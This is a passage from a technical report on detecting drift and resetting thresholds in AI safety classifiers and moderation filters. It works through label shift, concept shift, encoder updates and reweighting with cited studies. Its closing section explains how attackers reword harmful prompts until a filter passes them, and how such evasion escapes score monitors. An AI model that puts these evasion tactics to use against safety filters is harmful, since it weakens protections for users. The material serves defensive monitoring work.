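| Score | Corrected score | Inputs | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 850 | 400 |
| 0.55 | 0.11 | 5,091 | 550 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 1,836 | 20 |
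| 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 992,223 | 30 |

After the correction, only the first group reaches the 0.2 threshold, so the filter stops flagging the second. Each day, the operator blocks about 4,540 fewer harmless prompts but lets through 550 more harmful ones, and the catch rate drops from 95% to 40%. This is the better choice if missing a harmful prompt is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Many operators would still refuse it, which suggests that they want a minimum catch rate and should set the threshold to meet it.

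Leaving the threshold unchanged is more dangerous when the harmful share rises. If the share rises from 1% to 10%, r = 11 and a prompt scored 0.10 has a 55% probability of being harmful. The filter passes about 3,640 prompts with that score a day, of which 2,000 are harmful.

The correction also needs an estimate of the new harmful share, and a bad estimate can move the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose the share stays at 1%, but a new jailbreak cuts the catch rate to 50%. The flag rate falls to 0.995%. An operator who assumes label shift will conclude that the harmful share has halved and raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.32, even though the filter already misses half of the harmful prompts.

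### Thresholds set as a quantile

An operator with limited review capacity may flag the highest-scoring 1% of each day's traffic. The threshold is then a quantile of the scores, recomputed every day, and the flag rate is 1% by construction. This makes the reviewers' work easier to plan, but it means the flag rate cannot indicate drift.

The next table compares this rule with the example filter's fixed threshold. The last column shows the results if the filter ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so real results would be worse.

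| Harmful share | Flag rate, fixed threshold | Misses a day, fixed threshold | Flag rate, top 1% | Fewest possible misses a day, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 50 | 1% | 0 |
| 1% | 1.445% | 500 | 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 5.2% | 2,500 | 1% | 40,000 |

When the harmful share reaches 5%, there are 50,000 harmful prompts a day and only 10,000 flags, so the catch rate can't exceed 20%. The quantile threshold keeps the flag rate at 1%, so someone who watches only that rate sees no change. A fixed threshold would have more than tripled the flag rate, and almost any monitor would have raised an alarm.

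Operators can still detect drift from the scores. As harmful prompts become more common, the lowest score in the top 1% rises, so the operator should record that cut-off every day and monitor it. Alternatively, the operator can keep counting the inputs above a fixed score, even though the filter no longer uses that count.

One advantage of a quantile threshold is that it moves down with the scores if a software update or formatting change lowers them all without changing their ranking. The filter then flags the same prompts as before, while a fixed threshold would flag fewer. Quantile thresholds therefore suit systems with an unstable score scale and a steady class mix, but a safety filter's class mix may not stay steady.

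### Changed harmless traffic

A threshold set to cap the false-positive rate depends only on how harmless prompts score, and those scores can change whenever new users arrive. Suppose 5% of harmless traffic starts coming from a new group whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as toxicologists, and the filter flags 10% of their prompts. The overall false-positive rate becomes 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%, nearly twice the 0.5% cap. The filter now wrongly flags about 9,650 prompts a day, up from 4,950, and precision falls to 50%.

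The flag rate rises to 1.915%, and an operator who assumes label shift would conclude that harmful prompts have risen to 1.5% of traffic. Under the cost rule, that operator would lower the threshold and block more of the toxicologists' work.

This kind of staleness is fairly cheap to check, because reviewers need to label only flagged inputs. The false-positive rate is

f = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − π),

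and when harm is rare, 1 − π is so close to 1 that a rough guess at π is enough. If reviewers label 500 randomly chosen flagged prompts and find 252 harmless ones, the estimate is 0.975%, with a margin of about 0.09 percentage points either way. This shortcut doesn't work for the catch rate.

Operators can set a threshold without labels by treating all live traffic as harmless, since 99% of it is, and flagging the top-scoring 0.5%, but the example filter would then miss at least half of the harmful prompts. It could flag only 5,000 prompts a day, while 10,000 harmful ones arrive. Because harmful prompts outnumber the allowed flags, they largely determine where the threshold falls, even though they make up only 1% of traffic.

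Raising the threshold for everyone would restore the cap but lower the catch rate. If the operator can identify the new group, for example by customer account, a separate threshold for that group would lower the catch rate less, but it would also give people who write harmful prompts a reason to join the group.

### A changed classifier or encoder

A score also changes meaning when developers update the model that produces it. OpenAI's moderation service scores text and images in categories such as violence and self-harm. Its *Moderation* guide says that the company plans to keep upgrading the model and that "custom policies that rely on `category_scores` may need recalibration over time." A customer's program that uses the model name in the guide's examples, which ends in "latest", can start receiving scores from a new version without any change to its code.

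One such upgrade deliberately changed what the scores mean. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced that the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. According to documentation for an earlier version, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, the scores should not be interpreted as probabilities. A threshold tuned by trial and error on the old scores would not necessarily suit the new ones, even if the new model was better at every task.

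Other providers have given less warning. Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, became the standard measure in much toxicity research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found results that shifted when its developers silently retrained the model. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that toxicity scores generally fell over time, so a language model tested later could look safer than its predecessor only because the scoring had changed. Scores for all the other attributes changed too, most of them by more than toxicity scores did. When toxicity scores fell, a site that removed comments above a fixed score would have removed fewer of them. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and any site that moves to another service will need a new threshold.

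The change can also come from upstream. Some classifiers take embeddings from a separate language model as input, and an update to that model changes every embedding. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They computed unit-length embeddings for 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with a small Qwen language model. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments, then perturbed the test embeddings by increasing amounts while leaving the classifier unchanged.

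The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The main disturbance was random noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension.

| Noise σ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | AUC of 85% to 90% |
| Below 0.01 | AUC falls by less than 5% |
| 0.028 | AUC of 49.75% |

Average confidence fell much less, from 85% to 73%. Confidence was above 80% for 72% of the wrong verdicts. Random noise pushes many weighted sums across the decision threshold without making them smaller on average, so the scores stay extreme.

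The drift was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate σ = 0.02 with 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. But their formula adds independent noise in each of 896 dimensions, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. That is 60% of the embedding's length and turns it by roughly 31 degrees. By the same calculation, the classifier failed when the noise was somewhere between 30% and 84% of the embedding's length. Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to all embeddings. This is hard to explain with a linear classifier, because such a vector moves all the weighted sums by nearly the same amount. That could make the threshold wrong but should hardly affect the ranking, which is all the AUC depends on.

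Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence will not reliably detect such failures, but their own figures are more encouraging. Because two-class confidence can't fall below 50%, a drop of 12 points is almost five standard errors even with windows of only 200 inputs, so a monitor that compared the average with a reference would very probably raise an alarm. An operator who looks only at the current value is more likely to miss the drop, since an average confidence of 73% doesn't seem alarming in itself.

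They also acknowledge that real updates may not resemble their noise and that the size of the drift in production updates is unknown. Their advice to retrain the classifier whenever the encoder changes is still sound, because embeddings from different encoder versions aren't comparable.

### Replaying old inputs

A replay test extends the daily check on stored embeddings to the whole system. The operator runs a fixed set of labelled prompts through the filter every day and after every release, and compares the scores with those from the first run. Any difference beyond rounding error must come from the software.

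Choosing a new threshold takes more prompts than detecting a change, and it requires the prompts' labels. Suppose the set contains 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, and at a threshold of 0.5 the old version usually flagged 50 of the harmless ones and 950 of the harmful ones. The new version flags 20 of the harmless prompts at 0.5 and 50 at 0.38, so a threshold of 0.38 restores the false-positive rate of 0.5%, to within about 0.14 percentage points. If the new version flags well under 950 of the harmful prompts at 0.38, it is worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, and no threshold will restore both error rates.

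A replay test can't detect a change in the traffic. When the service opened in Brazil and the catch rate fell from 95% to 89%, the stored prompts would have received the same scores as before. The test is most informative when run alongside a monitor of live scores.

| Replayed scores | Live scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | The traffic changed |
| Changed | Changed | The software changed, and the traffic may have changed too |
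| Changed | Same | The two changes offset each other, or the update affects only inputs that are rare in live traffic |
| Same | Same | Neither changed in a way that affects the scores |

If both have changed, the operator can separate the causes by running the old and new versions side by side on current traffic for a few days. Customers of a hosted service usually can't do this after the provider withdraws the old version, so they should store scores for recent traffic as well as for the replay set.

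Operators should also add newly labelled prompts to the set from time to time while keeping the original ones. A threshold chosen on a three-year-old set accounts for the new software but not for any changes in traffic over those three years.

### Reweighting old labels

When the traffic has changed, the operator can weight the old labelled data to resemble it, as PAPE does to estimate accuracy, and then choose the threshold on the weighted data. Each old input x gets the importance weight

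w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

This is valid under covariate shift, provided that every kind of new input also occurred in the old data.

In the Brazilian example, Portuguese went from 10% of traffic to 40%, so each old Portuguese prompt gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each old English prompt gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. If the operator has 300 old harmful prompts, 30 of them in Portuguese, their weighted catch rate is 89%, which matches the true catch rate on the new traffic. The operator could then lower the threshold until the weighted catch rate returned to 95%.

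Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few inputs. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is 150 in this example. The 300 weighted prompts are about as informative as 150 from the new traffic would be.

In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, for example from the probabilities of a domain classifier trained on embeddings. Leong tested this on four safety classifiers as part of conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of possible labels ("harmful", "harmless", both or neither) and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The method sets its cut-off on labelled examples so that coverage, the rate at which the set includes the true label, meets a target, here 90%.

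For three of the four classifiers, the weighting had almost no effect. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and Leong had only 300 old examples and 200 new ones. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear domain classifier can nearly always separate the two samples perfectly, whether or not they differ in any meaningful way. Leong's domain classifier gave every old example a near-zero probability of being new. Because Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, all 300 old examples received a weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to not weighting them at all. The effective sample size was therefore 300, its maximum, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign of success.

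A control experiment confirmed that part of the problem is overfitting. Leong randomly split one classifier's old embeddings into two groups, so there was no shift between them. The domain classifier still sorted its training examples with 94% accuracy, but its AUC on held-out examples was 53%, close to chance.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with PCA before training the domain classifier prevented the weights from collapsing. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128.

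These gains say little about whether reweighting can repair a threshold:

- All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the change was not covariate shift alone. No weighting of harmless examples can show how the classifier scores harmful ones.
- Leong did not measure how often the method abstained. A set that contains both labels always includes the right one, so coverage can rise simply because the method commits itself less often.
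- He tested the reduction to 32 dimensions on only one of the three kinds of change in this part of the study.

DeBERTa was the only classifier whose weights did not collapse, but its results suggest that reweighting can be unreliable even when it appears to work. Reweighting raised its coverage by 39 points on reworded prompts, but by only 2 points on prompts with an optimised suffix. On public jailbreaks, coverage reached 98.5%, above both the target and the 91% before the change, so the method seems to have overcorrected.

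It is sensible to check the domain classifier on held-out inputs and to inspect the weights. If nearly all the weights are at the lower limit, the operator should reduce the number of dimensions or weight by a few known variables, such as language and length. If the held-out accuracy is close to 100%, the two samples barely overlap, and only new labels can help.

### Restoring a guaranteed precision

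*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these repairs in a controlled setting. It studies selective predictors, which act on an input only when its score reaches a threshold and otherwise leave it to a human or a fallback. For example, a filter might block the input automatically. An exact binomial test on a labelled sample can certify that these actions are right at least, say, 90% of the time. The certificate applies only to traffic like that sample.

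Priye and colleagues used five models that sort users' requests by intent. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the intents, made up 6.25% of the original pool, and the researchers raised that share to as much as 30%. In a second series, they left the inputs unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors, a form of concept shift. The target precision was 90%.

| Change | Repair | Precision | Share of requests answered |
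|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | not stated |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Weights from the true class mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Weights from a domain classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | New labels | no certificate | none |

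Label shift could be corrected without new labels only by using the exact class mix, and the models then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, they answered more, but their precision fell below the target. Reweighting could not help in the second series because the inputs did not change, so every weight would equal 1.

A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was also slow to detect errors of the second kind. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 labelled cases only 11.3% of the time. By the time that many cases had been labelled, the system would already have acted on many of the wrong answers.

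Certifying a threshold again after each change can require many labels, especially if the threshold only just meets its target. If the limit is 10% errors and the true rate is 5%, about 179 labelled actions give an 80% chance of passing. An operator who wants fifty separate certificates, for example one for each category of harm, needs 450 labels per category, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%. The calculation applies to the precision of any filter, although Priye and colleagues did not design their system for rare harms.

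### Recalibrating or retraining

Moving the threshold and recalibrating the scores both leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. These fixes are enough when the scale of the scores or the class mix has changed. If the classifier has become worse at telling harmful from harmless, the operator has to retrain it.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans issued before 2010 and followed it year by year from 2010 to 2018. One policy left the model unchanged, one recalibrated it every year on the previous year's outcomes, and one retrained it every year on the previous three years. The fourth recalibrated it only when drift was moderate and calibration error was high, and retrained it only when drift was severe.

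| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error, percentage points | Average yearly change in the two measures combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 60.8% | 3.5 | 0.032 |
| Yearly recalibration | 60.8% | 2.6 | 0.042 |
| Yearly retraining | 66.1% | 2.5 | 0.031 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 64.1% | 3.2 | 0.029 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error by about a quarter and, as expected, did not change the AUC. It also made the model's reliability vary more from year to year than it did without updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new calibration curve partly fitted the noise in a single year's data. An operator who resets a filter's threshold every week using a few hundred labels could expect a worse version of the same problem.

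The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and it kept more than half of the AUC improvement from nine retrainings. Its advantage in steadiness is much less certain, because the confidence intervals of all four policies overlap. Rahman and Tabassum also chose its drift limits by trying many combinations on the same nine years they used to evaluate it, so it would probably do worse on new data.

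The policy can't run without labels, because its choice between recalibrating and retraining depends partly on the measured AUC and calibration error. The operator of a prompt filter would have to get these measurements from an audit that includes prompts the filter let through. If the harmful prompts it missed score just below the threshold, a lower threshold will catch them with tolerably few false positives. If they score 0.0003, like nearly all harmless traffic, any threshold low enough to catch them would block almost all prompts, and the operator has to retrain the filter.

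## Changes in the share or meaning of harmful inputs

Harmful prompts make up so little of a filter's traffic that their number can double, or the filter can stop recognising half of them, with almost no effect on the indicators. If the meaning of "harmful" changes while the prompts stay the same, the indicators don't move at all.

### Label shift in a rare class

Under label shift, harmful inputs become more or less common but look the same as before. If their share goes from π to π′, the input distribution changes by

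p_new(x) − p_old(x) = (π′ − π) × [p(x|harmful) − p(x|harmless)].

The flag rate and the mean score therefore change in proportion to π′ − π, which is tiny for a rare class. PSI and MMD² change roughly in proportion to its square. The next table shows the effect of doubling the harmful share in the example filter's traffic. The third column gives the number of inputs per window that a test of the flag rate needs for 80% power at the 5% level.

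| Harmful share | Flag rate | Inputs per window | Time to collect | PSI, flagged against passed | Extra misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1.445% to 2.39% | 3,300 | 5 minutes | 0.0048 | 500 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.59% to 0.69% | 112,000 | 2.7 hours | 0.00014 | 50 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.509% to 0.519% | 9 million | 9 days | 0.0000017 | 5 |

In the second row, the flag rate changes by about a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary variation over three hours could easily be larger, so the change is harder to detect than the sample size suggests.

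False positives cause much of the noise. At a harmful share of 0.1%, only 950 of the 5,945 prompts the filter flags each day are harmful. But even with a perfect filter, detecting the doubling would take about 23,500 inputs per window, because harmful prompts are so rare.

A better choice of features can't remove this limit. Maia Polo and colleagues separate different types of shift with an identity for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between new and old data:

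KL(x|y) + KL(y) = KL(y|x) + KL(x).

KL(y) measures the change in the class shares, KL(x) the change in the inputs, KL(x|y) the average change in the inputs within each class, and KL(y|x) the average change in the correct labels for given inputs. Under label shift KL(x|y) is zero, and no term can be negative, so KL(x) can't exceed KL(y). The same holds with old and new data swapped, and PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. If the harmful share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the PSI of any feature, score or embedding is therefore at most 0.0007, whatever bins the operator chooses.

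### Black-box shift estimation

An operator who assumes label shift can also solve the flag-rate equation for the new harmful share. This is black-box shift estimation, the companion to the detection method of Lipton and colleagues:

new share = (flag rate − f) / (c − f),

where c is the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. If the example filter's flag rate rises to 2.39%, the estimate is (0.0239 − 0.005)/0.945 = 2%. For a filter that names several categories of harm, the operator solves a system of such equations, one for each predicted category, using the confusion matrix from labelled data.

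The method makes the same three assumptions as black-box detection, and it also needs accurate values of c and f.

For a rare class, the estimated share is most sensitive to f, the false-positive rate. Chance variation in a full day's flag rate shifts the estimate by only about 0.025 percentage points in either direction. But an operator who measured f on 10,000 harmless prompts knows it only to within about 0.14 points, and nearly all of that error carries over to the estimate. This is tolerable when 1% of traffic is harmful, but at 0.1% the error can exceed the share. If the true harmful share stayed at 0.1% and the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, the estimate would roughly double to 0.21%.

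### The same flag rate from different causes

A more serious error occurs when the label-shift assumption is false. Suppose the example filter's flag rate falls from 1.445% to 0.97%. Half of the harmful prompts may have disappeared, or there may be just as many as before, but with half now using unfamiliar wording that the filter scores like harmless text, flagging only 0.5% of those prompts. The last column of the table shows a third case, in which the number of harmful prompts doubles and all the additional ones score like harmless text.

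| Per million inputs | Before | Harmful prompts halve | Half of them score like harmless text | Harmful prompts double, and the extra ones score like harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flag rate | 1.445% | 0.9725% | 0.9725% | 1.445% |
| Estimated harmful share | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 95% | 48% | 48% |
| Misses | 500 | 250 | 5,225 | 10,450 |

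The estimate of harmful prompts halves in both of the middle cases, although daily misses are 250 in one and 5,225 in the other. In the last case, the estimate stays the same while misses rise twentyfold.

Looking at the full distribution of scores doesn't help. In each of the middle cases, 0.5% of the scores follow the old harmful distribution and 99.5% follow the harmless one, so no KS test, PSI or confidence measure computed from the scores can tell these cases apart. In the last case, the scores have the same distribution as before the change. These cases illustrate the general result that unlabelled data can't determine accuracy. A test on embeddings from an independent encoder might detect the new wording, but at 0.5% or 1% of traffic the signal would be very weak.

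Reviewing flagged prompts does not distinguish the two middle cases either, since precision is 48.8% in one and 49.1% in the other. The cases differ in the prompts that the filter passes. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain about five misses if the filter had stopped recognising half of the harmful prompts, and most likely none if those prompts had disappeared. Treating two or more misses as evidence of a failing filter would give the wrong answer about 3% of the time in either case. An operator who sees the flag rate fall should therefore label a sample of passed prompts before concluding that harmful prompts have become rarer.

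### When the correct label changes

Under pure concept shift, the input distribution stays the same, so KL(x) is zero. The change is entirely in KL(y|x), which nobody can measure without labels.

In the earlier example of a changed policy, requests for help finding a private person's address were reclassified as harmful. If the filter receives 3,000 of these requests a day and flags only 15, the same rate as for harmless text, the catch rate falls from 95% to 73% and daily misses rise from 500 to 3,485. The prompts, embeddings and scores are the same as they would have been under the old policy, and even precision stays at 66%.

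The effect of relaxing a policy is easier to notice. If the new wording permits 2,000 of the prompts that the filter now correctly blocks each day, precision falls from 66% to 52%, and reviewers who apply the new policy to flagged prompts will soon see the drop. Reviewing flags can therefore reveal that a filter has become too strict for its policy, but not that it has become too lenient.

An operator knows when its own policy changes, but it gets no notice when slang changes. An ordinary word can acquire a second, harmful meaning, so that the same prompt text is sometimes a request for something different. A new kind of harm can also change what people mean by the same text. For example, if somebody discovers a fault in a common door lock, routine questions about how the lock works may become requests for help with burglary. In real traffic, the inputs often change too, because people use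 the new slang more often or ask more questions about the lock. A monitor can in principle detect that increase, but the increase may be small, and its size doesn't indicate how many labels have changed.

### Experiments with injected shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested their label-free monitor, CALD, on controlled versions of label shift and concept shift. To create label shift, they resampled the test data to change the class proportions without altering the inputs within each class. To create concept shift, they kept the inputs and permuted the class labels, which reverses every label in a two-class problem. They measured detection by AUC, which here is the probability that the monitor rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one. Six of their ten datasets show the range of results.

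| Dataset | AUC, no shift | AUC, label shift | AUC, concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, census records | 51% | 98% | 51% | 65 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | 55% | 98% | 55% | 91 |
| Waterbirds, bird photographs | 56% | 92% | 56% | 98 |
| Bank Marketing, customer records | 61% | 57% | 60% | 83 |
| Covertype, forest records | 57% | 100% | 79% | 87 |
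| UCI Heart, patient records | 88% | 76% | 87% | 52 |

On nine of the ten datasets, the AUC under concept shift was within three percentage points of its value with no shift, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. Covertype was the exception because the sampling method also changed the inputs slightly, and the monitor detected that change.

The monitor detected label shift with an AUC of 92% or more on seven datasets. It missed the shift on Bank Marketing and a hospital readmissions dataset, where inputs from different classes are so similar that even a large change in the class mix hardly alters the inputs. The UCI Heart result is hard to interpret because the AUC was already 88% with no shift. Label shift barely changed the classifier's accuracy, so the monitor usually detected the shift that did little damage and missed the one that severely reduced accuracy.

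The concept-shift result follows from the design, because the inputs were the same. The label-shift results are more informative, but Nguyen and colleagues used only two random seeds and made large changes to the class proportions. Their results don't show that the monitor would detect a class growing from 0.1% to 0.2% of inputs.

Real drift may combine several changes, and the visible ones can give a misleading impression of the damage. In an experiment on payment transactions, Solozobov added noise to the inputs in one series and combined weaker noise with wrong labels in another. He summarised his label-free indicators in a health score from 0 to 1 and compared it with a score that used the true labels. The indicators responded only to the noise, so by the last period the series with wrong labels looked healthier, scoring 0.159 against 0.105. The score that used true labels showed that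 this series was in fact worse, at 0.037 against 0.121.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) examined a more realistic change in meaning. They trained a classifier on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict who had sought treatment. They then fitted a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each variable from its causes. This let them weaken one relationship without changing the rest of the data-generating process. In their scenario, employees still report that poor mental health interferes with their work, but fewer of them seek professional help.

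They weakened the link in 20 steps, up to a maximum of 50%. The classifier's precision fell from 78% to 69%. It dropped below their chosen minimum of 70% when the link was about 35% weaker, though in repeated simulations that point varied from 21% to 44%. They compared this decline with three kinds of monitor:

- KS tests on the classifier's three most important features found no significant change.
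- The reconstruction error from PCA, which rises when inputs no longer fit the usual pattern, never reached its alarm limit.
- The largest Jensen–Shannon divergence among the 22 input features often exceeded its limit, but not in step with the damage. It raised an alarm when the link was 5% weaker and precision was still 78%, and none when the link was 32.5% weaker and precision was 68%.

Lafrance and colleagues attribute the third monitor's alarms to sampling noise. They also ran KS tests on the label, treatment, and report that the p-values stayed well above 0.05 throughout, but their results include one of 0.004. This isolated value looks like chance. A live monitor couldn't have run these tests because it wouldn't have had the label.

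As in the other experiments, the simulation left the input distribution unchanged, so the monitors had no real drift to detect. The estimate of how far the relationship could weaken before the classifier became unreliable is more useful. An operator can run a cruder version of this stress test on a prompt filter before changing its policy. Reviewers relabel a stored sample under the proposed wording, and the operator recalculates both error rates from the saved scores. The sample must include prompts that the filter passed.

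### Monitoring by category, language or user group

Dividing traffic into groups makes it easier to detect a change that affects only one of them. If that group makes up a share g of traffic, the overall flag rate moves by g times the change within the group. Testing the group separately reduces the traffic needed to detect the change by a factor of about 1/g, provided that the group's flag rate is normally similar to that of the rest of the traffic.

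Suppose new slang appears in a language that makes up 2% of the example filter's traffic, and the catch rate in that language drops from 95% to 50%. The flag rate falls from 1.445% to 0.995% in that language, but only to 1.436% overall. The table shows how much data is needed to detect the drop with 80% power. Its last row assumes the operator monitors 50 groups of the same size and applies a Bonferroni correction.

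| Test | Level of each test | Inputs per window | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 5% | 27.5 million | 4 weeks |
| The affected language only | 5% | 9,300 | 11 hours |
| Each of 50 groups | 0.1% | 20,300 | 1 day |

Without the correction, 50 tests at the 5% level would give an average of 2.5 false alarms per run. The correction roughly doubles the data needed, but that increase is small compared with the gain over testing all traffic. Smaller groups are harder to monitor. A language with 0.1% of traffic would take about 20 days to supply 20,300 prompts, and only about 10 prompts a day would be harmful.

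The choice of groups also matters. The operator can identify language and customer type for every prompt, flagged or not. But if the filter assigns harm categories only to the prompts it blocks, a new kind of harm that it passes won't appear in any category. Breaking flags down by harm category also leaves the same ambiguity as the overall flag rate, since fewer flags for weapons may mean fewer dangerous requests or more misses.

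A separate topic classifier can sometimes show why a filter is flagging fewer prompts. Suppose 5,000 prompts a day mention weapons, the filter normally flags 3,000 of them, and the number of flags falls to 1,500. If the number of weapons prompts has also fallen by 1,500, the filter is probably receiving fewer dangerous requests. If it is still 5,000, the filter is probably missing some that it used to catch. This check fails if the prompts' new wording also hides their topic, and no way of grouping prompts can reveal a policy change that leaves every prompt and score the same.

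### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating toxic comments that monitors both the text as a whole and harm-related changes. The system starts an update if any of seven values exceeds its limit. One value is the distance between the character patterns of old and new texts. Three come from the classifier's scores, including the average entropy, which is highest when scores are near 0.5 and zero when they are all 0 or 1. Two use annotations that mark attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or ethnicity. The last is the share of all comments that are toxic but missed, and measuring it requires true labels.

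The researchers tried the system on two changes. In the first, they trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, and tested it on DynaHate, which people wrote to challenge hate-speech classifiers.

| Monitored value | Data needed | Limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
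|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between character patterns | Text | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rise in average entropy | Scores | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219, alarm |
| Rise in average score | Scores | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141, alarm |
| Rise in flag rate | Scores | not stated | −0.001 | 0.165, alarm |
| Rise in rate of identity attacks | Annotations | 0.005 | 0.033, alarm | not available |
| Rise in average identity-attack rating | Annotations | 0.01 | 0.031, alarm | not available |
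| Rise in share of comments toxic but missed | True labels | 0.005 | 0.012, alarm | 0.131, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that harm-related monitors detect risks that a monitor of all text misses. The Civil Comments results support this only for an operator with annotations or labels, because none of the four monitors that could run on unlabelled traffic raised an alarm there. The score monitors did respond on DynaHate, but the change of dataset was much larger than the change most filters would face from one week to the next.

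The limits would also need adjusting for rare harms. The published miss and recall figures imply that about half the comments in each test set were toxic. In the example filter's traffic, where 1% of prompts are harmful, the catch rate would have to fall from 95% to 45% before the share of all prompts that are harmful and missed rose by 0.005. Monitoring the miss rate among harmful prompts would be better.

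Xin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the system. Any one monitor can start an update, so seven independent monitors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would have a combined rate of 30%.

After an alarm, the system updates the classifier with 800 labelled examples. It favours toxic comments with low scores, but also includes uncertain cases and harmless comments with high scores. On Civil Comments, the update raised the catch rate from 84.5% to 87.8%, while the false-positive rate, inferred from the published accuracy figures, stayed at about 21%. On DynaHate, the catch rate rose from 71% to 85%, but the inferred false-positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, which is too high for a usable filter.

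Part of the improvement may come from the decision threshold alone. The researchers set the original classifier's threshold on old data and the updated classifier's on new labelled data, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments each time. They did not test the original classifier with a new threshold. Their comparison with a classifier updated on randomly chosen examples is also doubtful, because that classifier has both a lower catch rate and a smaller share of missed toxic comments, which is impossible if both updated classifiers were tested on the same comments.

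True labels arrive late in live use, so Xin and colleagues suggest replacing them with delayed reviews, disagreement between models, or lists of high-risk words. They did not test any of these substitutes.

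## Inputs crafted to pass as safe

Rare harmful prompts are hard to detect even when nobody is trying to hide them. Attackers make detection harder by dropping the wordings that the filter flags and keeping those that it passes.

### Why evasion leaves little trace

Suppose someone rewrites a harmful request until the example filter passes it, and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. On average, the filter will flag 19 attempts before one passes. The operator won't notice 19 extra flags, because the daily total of 14,450 already varies by about 120 by chance. If the person then shares the successful wording and 1,000 people a day use it, the filter flags none of their prompts. Daily misses rise from 500 to 1,500, but the flag rate barely changes, falling from 1.445% to 1.444%.

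Natural drift doesn't select inputs for their ability to pass the filter, so the filter still flagged most of the harmful prompts from Brazil. Sandoval and Topcu didn't select the prompts in their simulated campaigns this way either, and between 10.5% and 40.9% of each campaign's prompts slipped past the guard model. In a campaign of successful evasions, the rate would be close to 100%. Sandoval and Topcu state that their method assumes no adversary, so its success on those campaigns doesn't show that it would detect evasion.

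Evaders may also need very few prompts. One harmful answer can be enough for them, but a distribution test can detect the new prompts only if they make up a large enough share of traffic. An evader who knows about the monitor can keep the volume low or raise it slowly.

An attacker who learns only whether a prompt passed has no reason to keep changing it after the first success, so successful prompts may collect just below the decision threshold, where margin density would count them. In one experiment by Leong, a language model reworded 30 harmful prompts over 20 rounds, using the DeBERTa classifier's score as feedback. Only one prompt scored below the decision threshold of 0.5, at 0.47. A more powerful automated attack produced scores of about 0.01, similar to those of ordinary harmless prompts.

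### An evasion test on four classifiers

Leong took 22 harmful prompts that this automated attack had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. He added them to streams of harmless prompts and ran a KS monitor on the scores of each of his four classifiers, using 20 random seeds and two window lengths. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Its two alarms may have been due to chance, since it gave false alarms on 9.5% of drift-free streams in his main benchmark.

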